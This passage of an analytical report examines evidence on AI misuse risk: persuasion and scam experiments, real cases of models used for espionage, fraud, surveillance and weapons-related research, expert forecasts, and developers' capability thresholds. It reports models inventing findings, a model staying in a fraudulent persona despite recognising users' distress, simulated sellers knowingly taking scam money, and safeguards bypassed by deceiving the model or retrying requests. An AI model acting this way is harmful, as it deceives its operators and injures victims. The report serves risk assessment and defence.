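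However, the buyers were the same models playing a second role, so the 61% does not estimate how many people would pay. It also depends on the mix of buyers, since only the most guarded of the four types resisted. The experiment is better evidence about safeguards, because it shows two behaviours that a count of refusals would misjudge. In 133 conversations the seller identified the scam and took the money anyway, while some other models protected the buyer without refusing, by agreeing to payment on delivery.

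### Lasting effects and reach

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked to a model or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. For donations, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters because many people now talk to chatbots every week.

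A small lasting effect on each person can add up if a campaign reaches enough people, but the experiments provide little evidence about reach. Researchers recruited and paid participants to hold conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the comparison with debaters. Suppose a campaign contacted a million people and 1% of them agreed to a conversation that long. If each of those who agreed shifted by 1.9 points in the long run, the average shift across the million would be 0.019 points. Doubling the number who took part would raise that average as much as doubling the model's persuasive effect, and might be easier for a party or company that already has an audience.

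Fraud depends much less on either condition. The victim only has to trust a message until they click or pay, and the sender can ignore everyone who does not answer. If 1% of the same million people responded, the sender would have 10,000 possible victims. Low cost and high volume are therefore more dangerous in fraud than in politics, even where a model is less convincing than a skilled person.

Models can also help to stop scam and phishing messages. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 381 emails for phishing, and it was right about 97% of the time, with no false alarms. Slow scams are harder to catch. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them, probably because most of the messages were just friendly.

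## Misuse observed in AI systems already in use

Records of misuse can show which abilities people exploit in practice and how far they get, because the offenders chose the targets, models and methods themselves. Experiments on hacking and persuasion instead use simulated networks and paid volunteers.

Several kinds of organisation keep such records, and each sees a different part of an operation. AI companies can read what an offender asked a model to do, sometimes before the offender has approached a victim, but they usually cannot see what happens outside their platform. Security firms and government agencies, which investigate break-ins afterwards, can often establish what an intruder took, but may have to infer from the speed of the attack or from leftover files whether the intruder used AI. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence,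 drawing on misuse of Google's Gemini models, break-ins that its Mandiant division investigated, and its own research. Court records take longer to appear and cover only suspects whom the police catch, but the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence.

Incident databases collect published cases, often from news articles, which makes them useful for finding cases but poor for counting them. *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that covers findings Google published in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) and ITPro covered the same findings, so someone counting articles could count one attack three times.

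### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in unusual detail how attackers and a model divided the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

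The operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then explored the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main decisions: whether to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to get deeper into the systems, and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

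| Stage | Claude's time | Operators' time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The estimate leaves out the human work of building the software that coordinated Claude, which required some skill. The attack tools were mostly standard and freely available.

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. As a rough illustration, if AI took over 85% of a team's work, the same team could handle 6.7 times as many targets as it could without AI (1 ÷ 0.15). If checking false results added back a tenth of the original workload, the team could handle four times as many (1 ÷ 0.25), which is a much smaller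 advantage but still a large one.

### Hacking in 2026

Within a year, many other attackers were using similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents them as its most notable cases, not typical ones. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

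The table also includes the attack from Google's September findings. In that attack, a person broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up AI agents that collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

| Operation | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows |
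| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | In one theft, did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 organisations in 34 hours | Set the goals and demanded payment |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group with about 50 targets | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, even while its operators were away | Ran the programme and took part in the intrusions |
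| A French-speaking activist's campaign against 42 political, media and related targets | Helped write the tools, explored targets and checked findings | Chose the targets and published stolen data |
| Credential theft described by SiliconANGLE | Scanned for credentials, collected them and fixed its own technical problems | Broke in and set up the agents |

The activist's campaign is one of the few with a count of both attempts and successes. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets, or at least a third. This isn't a general success rate, because the activist chose the targets and may have preferred easy ones. Still, one person did considerable damage. The activist used stolen records and earlier leaks to build a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement, with tens of millions of rows of data.

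The Chinese-speaking group's agents produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a single month. Some may not be real, since Claude made up findings in 2025, but the group confirmed several in its own laboratory. Other attackers have automated some of the checking. One Russian-speaking criminal had agents retest each finding before adding it to a report. The same criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to one.

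Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The attackers include spies with apparent links to the Russian state, an established extortion group, and two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. The activist's case fits the conclusion better, but it is unclear how much that person already knew. Across these cases, the evidence that AI lets capable attackers do more is stronger than the evidence that it makes beginners capable.

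A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so the most automated attacks were not always the most harmful. Automation mainly reduces the effort an attack takes, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that would once have been too much trouble.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports in its November edition that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several agents that work on their own.

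### Fraud

Fraud probably affects more people than any other misuse described here, but AI's share of it is hard to determine from official figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, most of them from fraud. That total does not separate out cases involving AI, and it excludes losses that victims never reported.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The model helped to invent personas, write and translate messages, and make images of forged documents. Staff ran the conversations and also used the model for office work, including keeping records of workers' debts and fines. Some of the workers may have been trafficked. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its members mentioned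 individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses and does not know the total.

Another case was far more automated. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people on a network of over 20 dating apps. The Chinese studio behind the apps advertised the service as fully human and charged users for continued messaging. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so the apps would seem authentic.

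Claude generated about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or 169,000 a day. The studio would have needed about 170 people to write that many, assuming each could write 1,000 messages a day. In a few conversations, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Similarly, Squire's simulated sellers sometimes recognised a scam and took the money anyway.

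Most scam operations probably fall between these two. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined an automated chatbot with staff who prompted ChatGPT by hand. Plenty of fraud still depends on large workforces. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a site covering about 197 acres.

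### Surveillance, propaganda and weapons

Governments and their contractors have used models mainly as cheap substitutes for programmers and analysts. Anthropic reports that one person, probably a consultant, used Claude to build most of a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards, and its developer removed a check for a legal warrant. It runs on local AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the developer's account.

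Claude did not refuse harmful requests consistently. It refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but helped with many of the software tools for the profiling. A tool for collecting data can look like ordinary software, so its purpose is harder to recognise than that of a request to profile a dissident. In a Chinese case, Claude first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but on a later attempt gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

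Propagandists had less success because few people saw their work. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most attracted little attention. Of the nine influence operations in the report, those that reached the most real people used state media, including radio and television.

People also did much of the work in a Russian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in October. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to help run it and to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

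One weapons case shows the difference between writing software and building a working device. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why.

### Research that could support biological weapons

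Anthropic also published five biology cases, and believes no private company had shared evidence of this kind before. All five involved working scientists in places where the company does not offer its models. The company withheld the scientists' names and countries, and does not allege that they intended harm.

| Subject | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the original funding application | Later edited research documents, and wrote software for the platform the scientists used |
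| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher off stronger models | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Allowed the work | Drafted a complete funding application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Largely allowed the work | Helped build a catalogue and software for designing new molecules |
| Redesign of toxins | Largely allowed the work | Helped with computer design and progress reports |

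In the bird flu case, the researcher had only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged their help limited and mainly clerical. In the poxvirus case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, supplied the application's central hypothesis and experimental design. That could save a specialist a lot of time, but the application proposed weakening a virus, and the researchers would still have had to do the experiments.

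Each of these projects could also serve medicine or public health, and a filter that checks only the request cannot reliably distinguish a scientist developing a painkiller from one developing a poison. The safeguards allowed the poxvirus application because the research had both beneficial and harmful uses and explicitly focused on weakening a virus. They largely allowed the venom and toxin projects because Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, not scientists from studying new compounds.

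Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research organisation, reviewed the report before its release. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". His description goes further than the published evidence, which establishes state-supported research with possible military uses but not a weapons programme.

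The scientists' secrecy is hard to interpret. Anyone using Claude from a country where it is unavailable has to hide their location, whatever they are working on. The toxin researcher's request that Claude keep the substances vague in official progress reports is harder to explain innocently. Even the scientists' own intentions may not show whether the work is meant for weapons, since many who worked for the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their research was defensive.

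The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want to use these models for sensitive work, but not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

### Did the offenders need the model?

Offenders may use a model simply because it is convenient. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "all threat actors" can now be assumed to use AI in some capacity. If he is right, finding AI in an attack is almost no evidence that the attack depended on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it.

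The total losses from scams that use AI can be much larger than the losses AI adds. Suppose scammers who used AI took $5 billion in a year, and AI had raised their takings by a fifth. Without AI they would have taken about $4.2 billion, so AI would be responsible for about $0.8 billion of the losses.

Anthropic tries to assess uplift in its cases by judging how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But its investigators have no comparison group, so they must estimate what the same people would have done without a model, which is difficult even in a controlled trial.

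The cases are more convincing when people did something they apparently could not do before. One Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic ran a covert recruitment effort in Syrian Arabic, using Claude to translate replies as they arrived. A hired translator could have done this, but would have cost more and would have learned about the operation.

Offenders' reactions to losing a model can also indicate how much it helps them. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research regained access to Claude within days of a ban, so the model was clearly worth some trouble. But the platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's model may therefore add little to what offenders can do while others are available, even if AI as a whole adds a lot.

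### What the counts leave out

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of these accounts used AI for attack tools such as malware. The figure covers only users Anthropic caught, so the share among all offenders may differ.

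Suppose 1,000 people use a company's model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to write scam messages. If the company catches and bans half of the malware writers and a tenth of the scammers, malware will account for 500 of its 600 bans, or 83%, though it makes up only half of the misuse. A rise in total bans could mean more misuse, more users or better detection. Without knowing how many offenders escaped notice, nobody can work out how common misuse is.

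Even counting offenders is difficult. Some of the hackers in the September report used AI access stolen from legitimate customers to run their attacks, so their activity appeared to come from those customers. In the poxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated people used a single account.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and have commercial reasons to care how they look. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when its September report appeared. Anthropic's report also accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the company's November findings and also promotes one of its security products. The findings could still be accurate, and Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards failed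 are more credible because they are embarrassing. But a company can easily leave out cases that would look worse.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without any company seeing their requests. A few cases are known, including the Malian platform and a Chinese developer of military targeting software who ran a local model. Anthropic learned of both because the developers also used Claude. Its records would not include someone who used only a local model.

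### How practice compares with the tests

Real attacks and the 2026 security tests in which models reached real outside systems by accident both support the main finding of the simulated attacks, that models can carry out most of an intrusion against a weakly defended network. The criminals and spies in the September report carried out such intrusions with weaker models than the ones that solved the British institute's hardest range. But they relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and systems without security updates, so their successes provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended networks.

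Irregular found little progress in avoiding detection, but in the Russian espionage case, the group's agents could keep changing their malware until security products no longer recognised it. The ranges barely tested this ability. The case fits the pattern from agent tests, in which models do best when they get a clear signal and can try again.

The dating-app fraud resembles the romance-baiting experiment on a much larger scale. Claude's personas sent an average of about 94 messages per user, so at least some users kept talking to them. The operators used human workers for the steps where automation might fail, which matches the experiment paper's description of real scams. Propaganda campaigns resemble the persuasion experiments less closely, because participants in those experiments were paid to listen, while most real campaigns struggled to find an audience.

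No confirmed biological attack appears to have involved help from a language model, so there is no real attack to compare with the tests. The five published cases concern research, not attacks. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak reassurance, because biological attacks were already rare. If they happened once a decade on average, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. If AI tripled the rate, the chance would still be 41%.

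## Forecasts and expert judgement

Some attacks have never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and a trial in which volunteers tried to cause an epidemic would be unethical. Evaluators therefore ask specialists or practised forecasters how likely such harms are. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against judging future risks only by past experience, because analysts may not have imagined some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't assign them probabilities. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios.

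Predictions also help people interpret the experiments that researchers can run. Once people know a result, they easily convince themselves that they expected it. In a post for METR (2026), a senior researcher on the Active Site laboratory trial recommends recording predictions in advance, a practice that gave the team a useful reference point for its own result.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

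The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected these predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Each predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without language models. The table gives the median predictions and the difference between them.

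| Group | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Virology and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

For the group with models, the superforecasters' prediction was 11 points too high and the virologists' was 35 points too high. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating what novices could do on their own. They expected 30% to finish without a model, more than four times the real figure, and thought a model would add only 10 points. People who do laboratory work every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups, but the combined figures suggest that they expected the models to help the most.

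Chance could explain some of these errors. If 12% of novices could finish without a model, a group of 76 would still produce five or fewer finishers about 9% of the time. But even the superforecasters, the most accurate group, expected too much from the models. If their prediction that 16% could finish with a model were right, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer finishers less than once in 200 trials.

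The ranking of the groups is less certain because the groups were small. The differences between them were not statistically significant, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the samples.

### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, which brought the median down to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the spread of the original estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

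Parry and colleagues had also asked how different results in a future trial would affect the estimates. The median risk was 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded. A simple formula nearly reproduces these three answers:

risk ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × s,

where s is the percentage of novices who succeed with models, and the risk is also a percentage. Under this formula, a fivefold rise in success only about doubles the risk, because 0.2 points of it do not depend on novices at all. That part could come from laboratory accidents or state programmes, for example. It is only a rough summary of median answers, but it shows why a surprising trial might not change someone's view of the overall risk very much.

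The forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the group with models would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the predictions ran from 6% to 7.5%, a gap of about one person in a group of 77. This close agreement is not strong evidence that the forecast is right, because the forecasters had seen the earlier result and one another's predictions and were no longer judging independently. After overestimating completion in 2025, they may now be underestimating it, since better advice on cloning alone might raise it to about 10%.

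### Matching the virologists five years early

Forecasters in an earlier survey made the opposite mistake and underestimated the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most thought that models would not match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology exam until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Matching a team was a harder test than the original comparison with individual virologists.

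The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched virologists on the exam. This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%. The experts had to imagine models reaching that level by early 2026, and those who expected it after 2030 may have estimated the risk in a world where AI had advanced much faster in every respect. The forecasters in the Active Site survey answered after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median was again 0.3%. They were different people answering a slightly different question, but if specialists believed this exam result multiplied the risk by five, their estimates should probably have been higher.

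Righetti combines expert judgements like these with historical cases and the frequency of comparable events to convert test results into an estimate of bioterrorism risk. This makes the assumptions visible, but an expert's mistake about one input affects the final estimate.

The 2025 survey was more encouraging about protective measures. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that estimates fell to 0.4%, almost the baseline, if models had safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. But the experts also assumed that developers kept the leading models closed. Open-weight models have since overtaken the average expert on the virology exam, so the 0.4% estimate is based on stronger protections than exist now.

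### Too high at the bench, too low on the computer

Forecasts of AI hacking ability have also been too low. After OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time it tested them, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI does not appear to have published a date or probability beforehand, so nobody can measure the error as precisely as in the laboratory trial.

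Predicting when models will solve a new range requires estimating how fast they are improving and how much harder the new range is than the old one. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models would handle tasks about three times as long in November as in April. But AISI could not say how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones, so even a perfect forecast of the models' progress would not have shown when they would solve it.

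Together, the laboratory trial and Zero Energy suggest that specialists expect too much of AI in physical work and too little of it in computer work. The virology exam fits this pattern, as do the results of a much broader 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the 38 out of 172 questions that now have answers.

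| Outcome by 2024 or 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| Average for this and three other AI results | 9.7% chance | 24.6% chance |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 (actual: $7.50) | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024 (actual: 0.01 million tonnes) | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

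The forecasters underestimated AI's progress on written tests and overestimated progress in technologies that require equipment to be built. Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial but less accurate than the experts about AI. They may tend to expect less change, which would make them more accurate when little changes and less accurate otherwise.

The case for a general rule is still weak. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, the laboratory trial and Zero Energy would have produced this pattern by chance one time in four. People are also more likely to talk about forecasts that fail than about those that hold, such as a cyber range lasting as long as expected. There are exceptions, too. Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive, although many people had feared a larger effect.

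The two cases also differ in who did the work, since novices used models in the laboratory trial, while the models attacked Zero Energy by themselves. Forecasters may therefore have overestimated how well people use a model, rather than how well AI copes with physical work. The computer trials of novices support this explanation, since participants often scored lower than the models did alone. Forecasting the results of a trial in which novices used models for hacking would help separate the two explanations. AISI could also learn more from its own range by publishing predictions before it tests other companies' models, which it expects to do.

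### Twenty-two hours with GPT-5.5

Experts can also judge a model by talking to it. In April 2026, three specialists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All had PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience with viruses and microbes. They wanted to assess the model's knowledge of sensitive subjects and how readily it shared that knowledge.

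Unlike in an exam, a specialist questioning the model can ask for reasons, introduce a complication or follow up a suspicious claim. One of the three specialists described a set of samples and a research aim, and GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model was probably not repeating something it had read. When the specialist showed it two figures from the study, it interpreted them correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 did.

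In the conversations, GPT-5.5 also misread a scientific paper and defended its false conclusion until the specialist pointed out the error. A single answer could not have shown this persistence, which a novice might have taken as confirmation. At other times the model said it would be guessing, which SecureBio had not seen in earlier models such as o3.

As in the agent tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes gave sensitive information even when it declined a request. It usually steered practical requests toward general discussion. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the model helps a novice, but an experienced person might still benefit from its assessment of which research directions are promising.

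These findings are hard to quantify. SecureBio mentions "occasional" misreadings of papers in one place and a single instance in another, but doesn't say how many papers the model discussed, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The match with the unpublished study is impressive, but it is one success in a conversation the expert chose, and agents chose experiments poorly in the more systematic LabBench test.

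Repeating the exercise would also be difficult. Each question depended on the previous answer, so another specialist would have a different conversation. The three specialists could not easily compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 because the models had different safeguards, and two of the three worked in fields where GPT-5.5 often refused to answer. The comparison would be fairer if specialists began with the same questions for both models and others rated the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The specialists would still need some freedom to ask follow-up questions, since that is how they found the misread paper.

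### Predictions that someone can check

Observation alone will not show which estimate of a rare disaster is right. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate, but only by a factor of 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012. The evidence would favour it by 20 to one only after nearly 250 such years.

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so trusting the most accurate forecasters would not favour either the optimists or the pessimists. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat that rule.

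Some forecasts about AI and crime will be easier to check. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median predictions for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

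| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If losses grew at the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, they would reach about $26.5 billion, slightly above the prediction for slow progress. The FBI's figures will show how close that is, but not how much of the loss AI caused. If AI progress falls between the two scenarios, there will be no clear test of either set of predictions.

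The same survey covered the broader question of whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the general public. Assuming such an event occurred by 2050, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in six by then. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower.

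A question's wording can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. Experts gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

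In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine a future attack and examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Investigators could compare each prediction with the facts of a real attack. But a single attack would be a limited test, because one unusual feature could make several predictions right or wrong together. If governments and companies correct the mistakes in time, the attack may never happen and the predictions may never be tested.

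## How separate results become a judgement about a domain

A company has to decide what safeguards a model needs before releasing it, usually long before anyone can check a forecast about rare disasters. The company gathers exam scores, agent tests and trials, and judges from them together whether the model is above a threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger protection.

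### From a scenario to a rating

Evaluators begin with threat modelling, which means describing how harm could occur. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from an association of AI developers, recommends starting with the worst plausible outcomes, based on past attacks and the views of specialists. Each scenario should specify the attacker, their skills and resources, and every stage of the attack. Evaluators then choose tests for the stages where most attackers fail and a model could help. CSIS also recommends recording which physical obstacles remain after the model has helped, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

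OpenAI follows these steps fairly closely in biology. Its scenario for a "High" rating is a novice who gets meaningful help to create a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it relies mainly on four exams in those subjects. It compares the model's score on each exam with a threshold taken from human experts. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four, though it passed one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct. OpenAI rated the model High.

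This rating assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for novices. If most would fail for another reason, such as being unable to get materials, a model could pass every exam without making an attack much more likely. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the best public check so far, models that did well on biology exams did not raise the number of novices who completed all the core tasks.

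A company also has to decide how many tests a model must pass to be rated High. Suppose that each of four tests gives the wrong result 20% of the time, and that the errors are independent. If one pass is enough, the company will wrongly rate 59% of harmless models High (1 − 0.8⁴), but will miss only 0.16% of dangerous ones (0.2⁴). If it requires four passes, it will almost never rate a harmless model High, but will miss 59% of dangerous ones. The contrast is less extreme in practice, because errors on tests of similar skills tend to occur together. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", so it decides the final rating by judgement.

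### Biology thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn similar lines for biological and chemical weapons.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: meaningful help for novices to create known severe threats | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon |
| Upper threshold | Critical: help for experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the whole process without people | CB-2: a working substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons |

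Both companies place their recent models between the two thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision to rate both models High. He doubts that they deserve a Critical rating but is not confident about this. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

The companies reached these conclusions in different ways. OpenAI decided whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical by using four tasks in which the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. The table gives the best score from any version of the model, including one trained not to refuse.

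| What the model had to predict | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

GPT-6 Astra missed every threshold, but by very different margins. On the first task, a simple method using a public protein model scores 0.288, and Astra's score was 77% of the way from there to the threshold. Astra did not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

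The thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four. Such a survey shows what score specialists would find worrying, not how they would score themselves on the tasks. OpenAI also names creative thinking as an obstacle to making new weapons, but none of the four tasks requires an original idea.

Anthropic relies more on exercises with people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the company's case depends on exercises in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Exercises with people come closer to testing the ability in question, but they are harder to repeat on the next model.

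### Cyber thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. An estimate of the risk itself would be more relevant, but nobody can calculate it reliably. Companies use different wording but broadly agree on two warning signs: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

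| Company | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind (level 1) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
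| Meta (first of three levels) | Automatically compromises a corporate network that follows best practice |

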